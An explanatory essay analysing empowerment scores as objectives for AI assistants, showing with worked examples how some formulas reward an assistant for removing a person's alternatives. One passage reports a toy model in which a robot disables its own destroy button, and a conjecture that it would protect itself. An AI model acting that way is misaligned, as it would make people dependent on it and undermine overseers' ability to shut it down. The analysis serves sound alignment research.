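# When empowerment scores reward an AI assistant for eliminating a person's other options

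## How empowerment is measured, and how control through an assistant is counted

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is measured in bits. Researchers first used it to guide the behaviour of robots and simulated creatures, which moved towards situations where their actions had the most effect. Over the past decade, several groups have proposed it as an objective for machines that assist people. Such a machine acts to keep a person's influence over the world high and leaves the person to use it, so it does not need to guess what the person wants.

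Suppose a room has three lamps, each either on or off, so the room has eight possible states. A person can set the lamps with three wall switches or ask an AI assistant for any of the eight arrangements, and the assistant always complies. The person's empowerment is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one state among eight. If the assistant removes the switches, the person can still get any arrangement by asking, so their empowerment is still 3 bits, even though they can no longer work the lamps without the assistant.

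The formula for an empowerment score determines whether an assistant trained to raise it can take away a person's tools, other providers and human helpers without lowering the score, or even raise the score by doing so. Researchers have proposed several formulas, all of which start from the same few ideas about information.

### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes three such questions, since log₂ 8 = 3. When some states are likelier than others, learning the state gives less information on average. Entropy measures this uncertainty in general as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the states. It equals 3 bits for eight equally likely states and 0 when one state is certain.

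Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Write A for the person's action and S for the state of the lamps afterwards. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The first term is an onlooker's uncertainty about the lamps before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the person picks each of the eight arrangements equally often, the onlooker starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and ends with none, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If the person always turns on all three lamps, the mutual information is 0 bits, because the onlooker had no uncertainty to begin with. It is also 0 bits if a wiring fault sets the lamps at random, because knowing what the person did doesn't help predict the lamps, even though they vary a great deal.

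Partial faults give values in between, and they reduce empowerment more than one might expect. If a lamp's switch does the opposite of what the person intends one time in ten, an even choice between on and off carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1 bit, because an onlooker who knows the person's choice still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp.

Mutual information depends on how the person behaves as well as on what the equipment allows. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, so it does not depend on how the person behaves. The person who always has the lamps on has a capacity of 3 bits and uses none of it. Some later proposals instead score the information people generate as they actually behave, here called realised information, and they give different results. Computing capacity requires only the probability of each outcome given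 each action. Information theorists call a table of these probabilities a channel. The word also refers to what the table describes, which may be a tool, a helper, an assistant, or any other route by which a person's actions affect outcomes.

### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

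empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on such sequences. The designer picks n, the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each new creature or task. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and in each case having more of it means having more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to count the moves open to them.

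Empowerment is measured by capacity rather than by the number of actions, because capacity accounts for actions that have the same result and for actions whose results vary. Noise lowers capacity, as the faulty switch showed. Several actions that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities give no more capacity than one of them, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating them as a single logical action. In the lamp room, the person's eight switch settings and eight requests make sixteen actions but only eight logical actions.

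In a deterministic world, each action fixes its outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the outcomes. If the person can bring about k distinguishable outcomes, that entropy is at most log₂ k. It reaches this maximum when the person sets aside one action for each outcome and chooses among those actions with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore log₂ k, so doubling the number of outcomes adds one bit.

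"Distinguishable" carries some weight here. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as covering both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if one looks only at the page, and different if one includes the feel of the hand moving. The lamp room has the same ambiguity. If the outcome included how the person went about it, by hand or by voice, the switches and the assistant together would offer sixteen outcomes, worth 4 bits, and removing the switches would cost a bit. Most people want switches for the sake of the light, so in the lamp example the outcome is the state of the three lamps and nothing else. (The lamp figures are worked here from the published definitions and appear in none of the papers.)

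### From a robot's motive to an assistant's objective

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should look after the empowerment of the person it works with as well as its own. In one of their simulations, human empowerment is highest when the robot blocks a laser beam that bars the person's way, because the person can then reach more of the room.

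*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added human empowerment to the reward of an assistant that learns by trial and error. Twenty people tested the method by steering a simulated lunar lander with a software copilot. On average, they landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a rough stand-in for empowerment, the spread of positions the lander could end up in.

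*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to larger problems by using learned representations of which future states tend to follow from which actions. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), the assistant maximises the influence of the person's actions on future states.

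In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) keep the aim but object that capacity has no clear connection to reaching goals. They replace it with individual power, which adds up how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals.

### Where the assistant enters the calculation

The 2005 definition involves one agent and puts everything else into "the rest of the system". When a person takes the agent's place, the assistant goes into the rest of the system along with the walls and the wiring. Salge and Polani state this in words: the robot becomes part of the external portion of the person's loop of action and perception. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write out the step that does it. In slightly simplified notation,

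p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b.

Here s is the current state, a is the person's action, b is the assistant's action and s′ is the next state. P describes how the world responds to the two actions together. The assistant's policy, π, is the probability that it does b in state s. The sum weights each possible assistant action by its probability, which produces a table that maps the person's actions to outcomes and no longer includes b. Capacity depends only on this table.

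A request for light passes through the formula as follows. Person and assistant move at the same time in this model, so a request needs two steps. In the first step the person asks for the left lamp only, and the spoken words become part of the state. In the second step the assistant, whose policy depends on the state, lights the left lamp. With an assistant that always obeys, the sum has a single term, and the person's request leads to "left lamp only" with probability 1. Setting the switches that way also leads to "left lamp only" with probability 1. The two rows of the table are identical, so the obeyed request and the turned switch count as one logical action. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score the whole sequence of states. The lamp example has to stick to the final state of the lamps, as the 2005 definition allows, because otherwise the spoken words would themselves count as an outcome.)

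The credit shrinks as the assistant becomes less dependable. Suppose the switches are gone and the assistant obeys nine requests in ten, on average, and otherwise sets the lamps at random. The person's capacity falls from 3 bits to about 2.33. If the assistant ignores every request, the capacity is 0.

A high score requires the assistant to respond consistently to requests, but not to obey them. An assistant that reverses every request, lighting exactly the lamps the person wanted dark, still turns eight requests into eight different states, which gives 3 bits. Salge and Polani make the same observation about a related measure, the influence of a person's actions on the robot's sensors. That measure does not depend on how well the robot's responses match the person's actions, as long as the robot always responds to a given action in the same way.

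AI-mediated control is the influence a person has only because an assistant carries out what they ask. The person's alternatives are all the channels they can use without the assistant, such as the switches, a rival company's product, or a neighbour who will help. After the averaging, the table does not show which outcomes depend on the assistant and which the person could reach without it.

### Should control through an assistant count?

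A score could exclude control through the assistant. It would then measure the person's unassisted empowerment, the capacity they would have if the assistant did nothing. In a room that never had switches, a person's unassisted empowerment is 0 bits whether the assistant grants every request or ignores them all. An assistant trained on this score could be rewarded for installing switches, but not for obedience, which is most of what people want from an assistant.

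Leaving out the control a person has through an assistant would be a serious loss for some people. Du and colleagues list elder care and prosthetics among the uses they have in mind, and a person who cannot reach a wall switch gains little from it. Salge and Polani see an assistant's reliable responses as a benefit in themselves, because they amplify the person's actions and the person can learn to use them as a sort of command language. Heitzig and Potham also calculate their measure under the assistant's actual policy. They expect this to produce a machine that follows instructions and commits in advance to how it will respond, since people can plan better when they know what the machine will do.

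It is also hard to find a principle that counts control through a light switch but excludes control through an assistant, since a switch works only because of wiring, a power station and the people who run it. The lander study also suggests that users may benefit from giving up some direct control. Participants' comments indicated that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but limited their own left and right thrust, and most of them managed to work with that. They also rated their control over the lander higher with this copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, though the difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. This was a small study of a video game, so it provides little evidence about what happens to people who depend on an assistant for years.

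Du and colleagues distinguish helping people act from acting for them. In their example, heavy objects block a hallway, and a robot could either clear a path or carry the person through. They say that their method clears the path. Capacity alone does not enforce this distinction. If the outcome is defined as where the person ends up, a robot that reliably carries the person wherever they point gives the same table of probabilities as an empty hallway. The score drops only if the robot carries the person to a destination it has chosen itself, because the pointing then has no effect.

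The case against full credit is that AI-mediated control lasts only as long as the assistant works and obeys. In the lamp room:

| What the person has | Capacity while the assistant obeys | Capacity if the assistant stops |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and assistant | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Switches only | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Assistant only | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A score based on the middle column is the same for the first three rows, but few people who had to live in the room would consider them equally good.

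A defender of capacity could reply that the fault lies in the model. If the assistant may break down, the designer should include that chance in the probabilities, and the average will reflect it. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for their own measure. Their robot would plan as if it might stop working at any step, which should discourage it from making people too dependent on its presence. This seems reasonable, but the protection depends on how accurately the assistant's reliability is estimated, and it requires a time horizon long enough to include the failure. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation of their method, which they think is best suited to short-term interactions.

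Better estimates would not remove a further difficulty, which is that the sum combines two different kinds of factor. P describes how lamps and wires behave, which the assistant cannot change by deciding to. The policy π describes what the assistant does, and the assistant or its owner can change it after the switches are gone. A person whose 3 bits all depend on π could lose them through such a change. Averaging the two factors together hides this dependence, which a designer would want to see.

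Counting the control a person has through an assistant also gives the assistant a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyse a toy case in which a person has more power while the robot is active, and the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most parameter settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently remove the power the person gets from it. Salge and Polani likewise conjecture that a robot serving human empowerment over a long enough horizon would protect itself as a means to that end. Such behaviour is welcome when the machine is doing its job, but much less so when somebody has good reason to get rid of it.

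On balance, control through an AI assistant should count for something, but it should not substitute for everything else. Three bits of control through the assistant are worth having, and they are worth more when the switches on the wall also work. Plain capacity gives both situations the same number.

### Three verdicts on a formula

The same test can sort all the formulas. It compares the score when the person's alternatives are in place with the score after they are eliminated and the assistant is left unchanged. A formula rewards elimination if its score rises, penalizes it if the score falls, and does neither if the score stays the same.

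By this test, plain capacity neither rewards nor penalizes removing the switches in the lamp room. That result depends on the situation as well as the formula. If a fourth lamp is added that has a switch but that the assistant cannot reach, the person starts with sixteen states, or 4 bits. Removing all the switches then leaves eight states, or 3 bits, so in this room plain capacity penalizes removing them.

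An empowerment score that is the same with or without the switches gives the assistant no reason to remove them, but another part of its reward can. Designers rarely use such a score alone. Du and colleagues, for example, propose a task reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment. Suppose an assistant with that reward finds its task very slightly easier with the switches gone, perhaps because nobody then changes the lamps without telling it. The empowerment term is the same in both cases, so the assistant gets a higher total reward by removing the switches.

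## When losing an option leaves the score unchanged

Removing the switches left capacity unchanged in the room with three lamps and lowered it in the room with four. Removing an option while everything else stays fixed never raises capacity, so capacity could not have risen in either room.

The proof takes a few lines. Capacity is a maximum over all ways of spreading probability among the person's options. Some of those ways give a particular option, a, no probability at all, and they are exactly the ways that remain once a is gone. So every choice open to the maximisation after the removal was open to it before, and the largest value in a smaller collection cannot exceed the largest value in a bigger one:

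capacity without a = max I(A; S) over p with p(a) = 0 ≤ max I(A; S) over all p = capacity with a.

Removing an option cannot raise capacity, because capacity is a maximum. Entropy alone does not have this guarantee. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, point out that the entropy indices biologists use to measure an ecosystem's diversity can fall when the ecosystem gains animals. If a population is split evenly between two species and many more of one species arrive, the index drops. Capacity avoids this because it is calculated using whichever proportions give the highest value. Scores that subtract a baseline, or that use how often a person actually takes each action, lose the guarantee, and some of them rise when options disappear.

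The proof also holds only if the remaining options stay the same. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a position from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places with one from which it can aim for any of three but often ends up in the wrong one. Capacity is higher in the first position. An assistant that replaced three unreliable options with two reliable ones could therefore raise a person's score while leaving them fewer places to go. But the gain comes from the added reliability, and keeping the third option alongside the two reliable ones would not have lowered the score.

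So an assistant trained on plain capacity gets no direct reward for elimination. The score falls or it stays the same, and there is an exact condition for when it stays the same. (The figures for levers and backups, like those for the lamps, are worked here.)

### The condition for redundancy

The condition compares an option's outcomes with those of the other options. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), summed over outcomes. Suppose an onlooker expects outcomes to follow the distribution Q, then learns that the person has picked an option whose outcomes follow P. The divergence measures, in bits, how much this should change the onlooker's expectations. It is zero when P and Q are the same and infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out.

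Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu (2016), in *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution*, give the standard test for whether a way of choosing among options achieves the capacity C, known as the Kuhn-Tucker condition. Every option in use must have a divergence of exactly C from the overall distribution of outcomes, and every unused option must have a divergence of C or less. The test for redundancy follows from this. Take option a away, and let C′ be the capacity of what remains and Q* the outcome distribution that achieves it. Then a is redundant if and only if

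D(Pₐ‖Q*) ≤ C′.

If the inequality holds, the best way of choosing without a still passes the test when a is restored but never chosen, so the capacity is C′ with or without a. If the inequality fails, that way of choosing is no longer the best, and any better one must sometimes choose a. Q* is well defined because the optimal outcome distribution is unique, even when several ways of choosing produce it.

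Nakagawa and colleagues compare the problem to drawing the smallest circle around a set of points. Each option is a point, Q* is the centre and the capacity is the radius. Erasing a point inside the circle doesn't change the circle, but adding a point outside requires a larger one. Divergence is not an ordinary distance, but the geometry is similar enough for the comparison to work. Ji and colleagues prove a version for agents that act over time and react to what they see, in which empowerment is the radius of the set of futures the agent can reach.

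Without the switches, the lamp room still has the eight requests, so Q* gives each arrangement a probability of 1/8 and C′ is 3 bits. Setting the switches to "left lamp only" produces that arrangement with certainty, so its divergence from Q* is log₂(1 ÷ (1/8)) = 3 bits. That equals C′, so the setting is redundant. Unreliable switches are redundant too, because if each lamp comes out wrong one time in ten, a switch setting has a divergence of only 1.59 bits, well below C′.

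Any option that ends in one of these eight arrangements has a divergence of 3 bits minus the entropy of its outcomes, so its divergence cannot exceed 3 bits. Once an assistant can produce each of these arrangements without fail, no other way of producing them adds to the score, however private or convenient it is. The fourth lamp's switch does add to the score, because the assistant cannot reach that lamp. Q* gives zero probability to any arrangement with the fourth lamp lit, so the divergence of its switch is infinite.

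When the assistant is unreliable, other options can raise the capacity. The assistant that obeys nine requests in ten and otherwise sets the lamps at random gave the person 2.33 bits. A dependable switch setting still has a divergence of 3 bits, which is more than 2.33, so it is no longer redundant. Even a single master switch that turns everything off raises the capacity to 2.42 bits. Asking for darkness then becomes redundant, since its divergence is only 1.81 bits.

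Whether an option is redundant therefore depends on what else the person has. Either the switches or a perfect assistant can be removed without lowering the score as long as the other remains, but removing both takes the person from 3 bits to 0. A group of options can be removed without loss only if each one is redundant given the options that remain. An assistant that followed this rule would never remove the person's last channel, but it could still remove the switches and leave itself as the only channel.

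The number of redundant options can be very large. Baniasadi, Favano and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs*, study a channel whose input is any probability between 0 and 1 and whose output is the number of successes in n trials. For example, a person might set a dial that controls the chance of a lamp coming on each evening, while an onlooker counts the lit evenings. The dial has infinitely many positions, but the person needs only finitely many to convey as much information as possible. With one evening, the person needs only the two ends of the dial. With n evenings, the number of positions needed grows no faster than about n/2, and Baniasadi and colleagues show that it grows at least as fast as √(n log log n). Removing all the other positions would leave the capacity unchanged.

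### Controls that partly overlap

Many controls partly overlap in what they do. Suppose a person uses a lever to push the temperature of a room up or down, and random disturbances with a variance of 1 push it too. The person's effort needs a limit, because with unlimited force they could send unlimited information through any lever. In this example, the average square of the push can be at most 30. Engineers call this kind of control Gaussian, and its capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 30), or 2.48 bits.

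A second lever that controls the same temperature adds little. The person puts 15 units of effort into each lever, so each push has a typical size of √15. The two pushes add up to 2√15, whose square is 60, so the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 60), or 2.97 bits. If the second lever controls the humidity instead, each lever still gets 15 units and carries ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits, for a total of 4 bits.

Between these cases, the second lever might move both quantities. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the standard method for such problems, called water-filling, which gives more of the effort to the combinations of actions that have more effect. With the same budget of 30, it gives these results:

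| What the second lever moves | Capacity with both levers | Added by the second lever |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity only | 4.00 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Humidity by 0.8, temperature by 0.6 | 3.73 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Humidity by 0.6, temperature by 0.8 | 3.42 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Temperature only | 2.97 bits | 0.49 bits |

Partial overlap reduces what a lever adds to the score by less than one might expect. A lever that acts more on temperature than on humidity still adds 0.94 bits, because it gives the person some control over humidity, which they could not otherwise change. Plain capacity therefore protects a tool fairly well if it does something the assistant cannot do, even if most of its effects are the same. It gives much less protection to a tool that only does the same thing by another route. The last half bit in the table comes from pushing both levers at once, and a backup that stays idle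 until the main control fails does not add even that half bit.

### What a backup is worth in bits

Suppose the assistant in the lamp room breaks down 1% of the time, and a warning light shows when it has. Without switches, the person has 3 bits 99% of the time and none otherwise, so the capacity is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 bits. With perfect switches the capacity is 3 bits, so the switches add 0.03 bits.

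Breakdowns reduce capacity more when there is no warning light. If the assistant sets the lamps at random on 1% of occasions and nobody can tell which, the capacity without switches is 2.90 bits, so the switches add about 0.10 bits. They add nothing if they fail whenever the assistant does, as they might if both were on the same fuse.

Losing the backup lowers the score only slightly because capacity is an average over many uses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that its practical meaning concerns coding over repeated uses. Someone sending a long stream of messages, 1% of which visibly fail, can resend the lost ones, which makes the stream about 1% longer. A person who needs the lamps on a particular night can't do this. If the failure happens that night, only the backup lets them choose among the eight arrangements, but the average multiplies those 3 bits by 0.01.

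The logarithm also keeps the expected loss small. If the assistant controlled a million outcomes instead of eight, a breakdown would reduce the person's empowerment by about 20 bits, and a 1% chance of a breakdown would reduce the average by only 0.2 bits. The average doesn't depend on when the failures happen. Over ten years, 1% of evenings is about 36, and the switches add 0.03 bits to the average whether those evenings are spread out or fall in one stretch of five weeks.

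A small improvement elsewhere can easily outweigh a loss like this. Suppose removing the switches makes room for equipment that lets the assistant offer a ninth arrangement, perhaps with one lamp dimmed. The capacity becomes 0.99 × log₂ 9, or 3.14 bits, compared with 3 bits with the switches and eight arrangements. Keeping the switches would give the higher score only if the assistant failed more than 5.4% of the time. This does not contradict the proof, since the other options changed too, but an assistant trained on capacity would still remove the switches.

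Arguably, 0.03 bits is a sensible value for a light switch. People go without backups for things that rarely fail, and a score that put a high value on every spare would reward filling the house with them. This reasoning seems right for lamps, because a dark evening does little harm, but it is much less convincing for a front door or a telephone, where one failure at the wrong moment can matter more than years of normal service.

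### Whether asking and switching are different outcomes

These results all take the outcome to be the final state of the lamps, but the designer could have chosen a different outcome. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) points out that, in a deterministic world, the same formula applies to any finite future variable, including what the person will observe. The choice of outcome changes which options are redundant. If the outcome is what the person sees, and they can see only two of the three lamps, their capacity is 2 bits and the third lamp's switch adds nothing to it.

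A finer description has the opposite effect. If the score covers the whole sequence of states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' does, asking and switching count as different because only a request leaves spoken words in the sequence. For a person who acts once, removing the switches then cuts the number of possible sequences from sixteen to eight and the score from 4 bits to 3, whereas the end-state score does not change.

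An assistant can easily get around the protection that scoring whole sequences provides. If it removes the switches but begins to accept typed requests as well as spoken ones, there are again sixteen sequences and the score returns to 4 bits, even though every sequence now depends on the assistant. The extra bit measured variety in how the person acts, which an assistant can supply with very little effort.

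Timing adds variety too. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has four goals and three steps to reach one. Empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, and each of these counts as a different outcome. The choice among four goals accounts for only 2 of those bits. Ji and colleagues construct cases with continuous states in which an agent has as many distinguishable behaviours as one likes, all leading to places within an arbitrarily small distance of one another. Capacity grows without limit, while any smoothly varying reward is almost the same whichever behaviour the agent picks.

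So a designer who wants the switches to count toward the score has to specify how using them differs from asking the assistant. The relevant difference is that the switches work without the assistant, and neither the final state of the lamps nor the sequence of states isolates that difference.

### Does a duplicate option make a person freer?

Economists and philosophers have argued over a similar question for decades. Their problem is to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer, and it began with a result that its discoverers disliked. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave room for only one ranking, which simply counts the options. van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, sets the axioms out:

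- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Pattanaik and Xu thought the counting rule naive and gave an example against it. Someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If each of them also gets a red car, they are still equally free by the last axiom, although the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the colour of the car.

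Capacity over end states is consistent with this objection. Suppose one person can only ask for the left lamp to be switched on, and another can only switch on the right lamp. Each has a capacity of 0 bits. If both then get a switch that controls only the left lamp, the first person has two ways to turn on that lamp and still has 0 bits, while the second can choose between two lamps and has 1 bit. Capacity therefore violates the last axiom, as well as the axiom that two options always offer more than one. It behaves like a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, which sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups.

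Van Hees objects that the grouping rule ignores how different the groups are, so it treats a blue train and a red bus as offering as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Capacity has the same fault in a deterministic world, where any two distinguishable states count as 1 bit, whether they differ by one dim lamp or by a house fire.

Measuring the differences is hard. Van Hees tries a weaker version of the last axiom, in which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. Suppose one person can have only a one-week holiday and another only a four-week holiday. If both are then offered a three-week holiday, the first person becomes freer than the second, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. If both are next offered a two-week holiday, the first person stays ahead, because two weeks is one week from the nearest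 option in each set. Making the same offers in the opposite order puts the second person ahead, even though each person ends up with the same holidays as before, so no ranking can satisfy both results. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction when using the distance to the furthest option.

Bervoets and Gravel avoid the contradiction by ranking sets only by their two most dissimilar members. They concede the odd consequence that walking and the train together offer as much diversity as walking, the train, a car and a bicycle. An assistant judged by such a rule could remove the car and the bicycle without lowering its score.

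Another approach, from Basteck and Lojkine (2025) in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, treats two outcomes as duplicates only if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might hold. By that test, the red and blue cars count as one option only for someone who could not possibly care about colour. Asking and switching remain distinct if the person might mind being overheard or might prefer not to rely on a company's product. This seems a better reason to count the switches than the fact that a record of states includes spoken words. Someone must still decide which preferences a person might hold, and if the designer leaves out the wish to be independent, losing the switches again leaves the score unchanged.

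A score based only on a person's current preferences can miss the loss of an option that the person has stopped wanting. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor rather than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. A ranking that counts only the options Bob likes best would show no loss. People who have asked an assistant to turn on the lights every evening for years may likewise stop caring about the switches, and a score based on their current preferences would then give the switches no value.

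Costella's own solution is to look at what options allow a person to express. A choice expresses a person's values only if they could have chosen something meaningfully different instead. On this view, a second way to turn on the same light can matter even if nobody uses it, because it makes using the assistant a choice. Without the switches, the person has to ask the assistant for light whether or not they approve of the assistant, and capacity does not measure this loss.

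## Scoring an assistant by the difference it makes

Plain capacity also credits an assistant for things the person could have done alone. In the lamp room with working switches, an assistant trained on capacity collects 3 bits for adding nothing. A designer can correct this by subtracting what the person could do anyway:

marginal-contribution score = empowerment with the assistant − empowerment without it.

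The second quantity, the reference term, is the person's unassisted empowerment. The designer calculates both for the room's current state, including any changes the assistant has made.

While the switches work, the score is 3 − 3 = 0 bits, which seems right for an assistant that adds nothing. If the assistant removes them, the reference term falls to 0 and the score becomes 3 − 0 = 3 bits. The person's total is still 3 bits, so plain capacity does not change, but the marginal-contribution score rewards the removal.

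The score also penalizes the reverse. Suppose the switches are already broken when the assistant arrives, so that its score starts at 3 bits. Repairing them would make the person independent and cut the score to 0. (These figures, and the others for lamps, journeys, keys and levers, are worked here from the definition.)

### Why subtract anything

The subtraction has worked well in another field, training many programs towards one goal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes systems in which each program is trained on its own private utility, while the designer cares about a world utility for the whole system. The designer could reward every program with the world utility, but that reward would also vary with what all the other programs did, so each program would be slow to learn which of its own actions had helped. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*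 instead uses a difference utility, the world utility minus a term that does not depend on the program's own move. One version, the wonderful life utility, typically makes the effect of a program's own moves much easier to learn.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) applies the idea to groups of language models that propose answers, from which a router selects one. In an experiment with nine models and school mathematics problems, the models learned faster when the reward was based on each model's contribution than when it was shared. The contribution-based reward still worked at twice the learning rate. With three models, Ben-Gal and Tong found no clear difference between the rewards.

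Both methods require that the program's own move not affect the subtracted term. Any move that raises the program's score then raises the world utility by the same amount. An assistant in someone's home can break this condition. In the lamp room, the assistant can change the reference term by removing the switches.

An example from Ben-Gal and Tong has the same arithmetic as the lamp room. A router uses the first model's answer 80% of the time and the second model's answer otherwise, and a correct answer earns 1. When both models are right, the expected reward is 1 and the first model's contribution is 0, because the second would have done just as well. When only the first is right, the expected reward drops to 0.8, but the first model's contribution rises to 0.8. So the first model gets more credit when the second gets worse. The first model cannot exploit this, because the two models answer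 without seeing each other's work.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a similar comparison to measure harm to a bystander. They train an assistant to help another person in a simulated grid of rooms and boxes. The harm is the bystander's realised information under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus the same quantity under the trained assistant. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. This comparison is harder to exploit than the score in the lamp room because it is not part of the assistant's reward and the reference assistant gets a separate run of the same grid.

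### When the person loses and the score rises

The person's total stays the same in the lamp room, but in other cases it can fall while the score rises. Suppose an assistant drives a person wherever they ask, and the person also has a bus pass. The car can reach seven places and the bus five, and three of these places can be reached by both. Staying at home is also an outcome, with or without the assistant. That makes eight outcomes through the assistant and six through the alternatives, with four shared, so the person can choose among 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 outcomes.

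With the bus pass, the total is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and the reference term is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so the score is 0.74 bits. If the assistant cancels the pass, the person loses the two places that only the bus reached, and the total falls to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without the assistant, the person can now only stay at home, so the reference term is 0 and the score rises to 3 bits.

Small losses also raise the score. If the bus stops serving one place that the car also reaches, the person still has ten outcomes with the assistant but only five without it, and the score rises from 0.74 to 1 bit. If the bus instead stops serving a place that the car cannot reach, the score rises to log₂(9/5), or 0.85 bits. An assistant that learns by trying small changes would therefore find that each of these losses raises its score.

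The same thing happens in every deterministic world where the person uses one route at a time. Let the assistant offer m outcomes and the alternatives n, with k outcomes in common. Leaving things as they are is always among the shared outcomes, so k is at least 1. After elimination, it is the only outcome the person can reach without the assistant. The two scores are

before: log₂(m + n − k) − log₂ n

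after: log₂ m − log₂ 1 = log₂ m.

The second is larger when mn > m + n − k. Moving everything to one side and factoring gives

(m − 1)(n − 1) + (k − 1) > 0.

Since k is at least 1, the second term is never negative. The first is positive whenever m and n are both at least 2, so elimination raises the score in all those cases. If m is 1, the assistant cannot change anything, and if n is 1, there is nothing to eliminate. In either case k must also be 1, both terms are 0, and the score stays the same.

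The result holds even if the assistant is much worse than what it replaces. Suppose the switches in the lamp room work perfectly, while the assistant obeys only half of the person's requests and sets the lamps at random the rest of the time. Removing the switches cuts the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 0.78, yet the assistant's score rises from 0 to 0.78.

| What the assistant eliminates | Person's total | Assistant's score |
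|---|---|---|
| Switches, with a perfect assistant | 3 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| Switches, including one for a fourth lamp the assistant cannot reach | 4 → 3 | 0 → 3 |
| Switches, with an assistant that obeys nine requests in ten | 3 → 2.33 | 0 → 2.33 |
| Switches, with an assistant that obeys half of requests | 3 → 0.78 | 0 → 0.78 |
| The bus pass | 3.32 → 3 | 0.74 → 3 |

Plain capacity penalizes elimination in every row except the first, but an assistant trained on the marginal-contribution score has a reason to eliminate the person's other options in all five.

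### The channels have to be substitutes

The proof assumed that the person uses one route at a time. Without that assumption, elimination does not always pay. Write E(A) for the person's capacity with only the assistant, E(B) for their capacity with only the alternatives, and E(A, B) for their capacity with both. The score is E(A, B) − E(B) before elimination and E(A) afterwards, so it changes by

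E(A) + E(B) − E(A, B).

Eliminating the alternatives therefore raises the assistant's score when the two channels together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Economists call such channels substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable. When the channels together are worth exactly the sum, elimination leaves the score unchanged. When they are complements, worth more together than the sum, elimination lowers the score.

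A safe that opens only with two keys is an example of complements. If the person holds one key and the assistant holds the other, neither can open the safe alone. The person has 1 bit of control (whether the safe is open or shut) with the assistant's help and 0 bits without it, so the assistant's score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the person's key disappears, the safe stays shut whatever anyone does, and the score falls to 0. So an assistant with this score would protect the person's key.

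Suppose instead that the assistant can turn on a lamp and the person can open a window with a handle. If the person can do both at once, there are four outcomes, worth 2 bits, and the score is 1 bit with or without the handle. If the person only has time for one, there are three outcomes, worth 1.58 bits. The score is then 0.58 bits, and removing the handle raises it to 1 bit. The lamp and the window are otherwise unrelated, but the limit on the person's time makes them substitutes.

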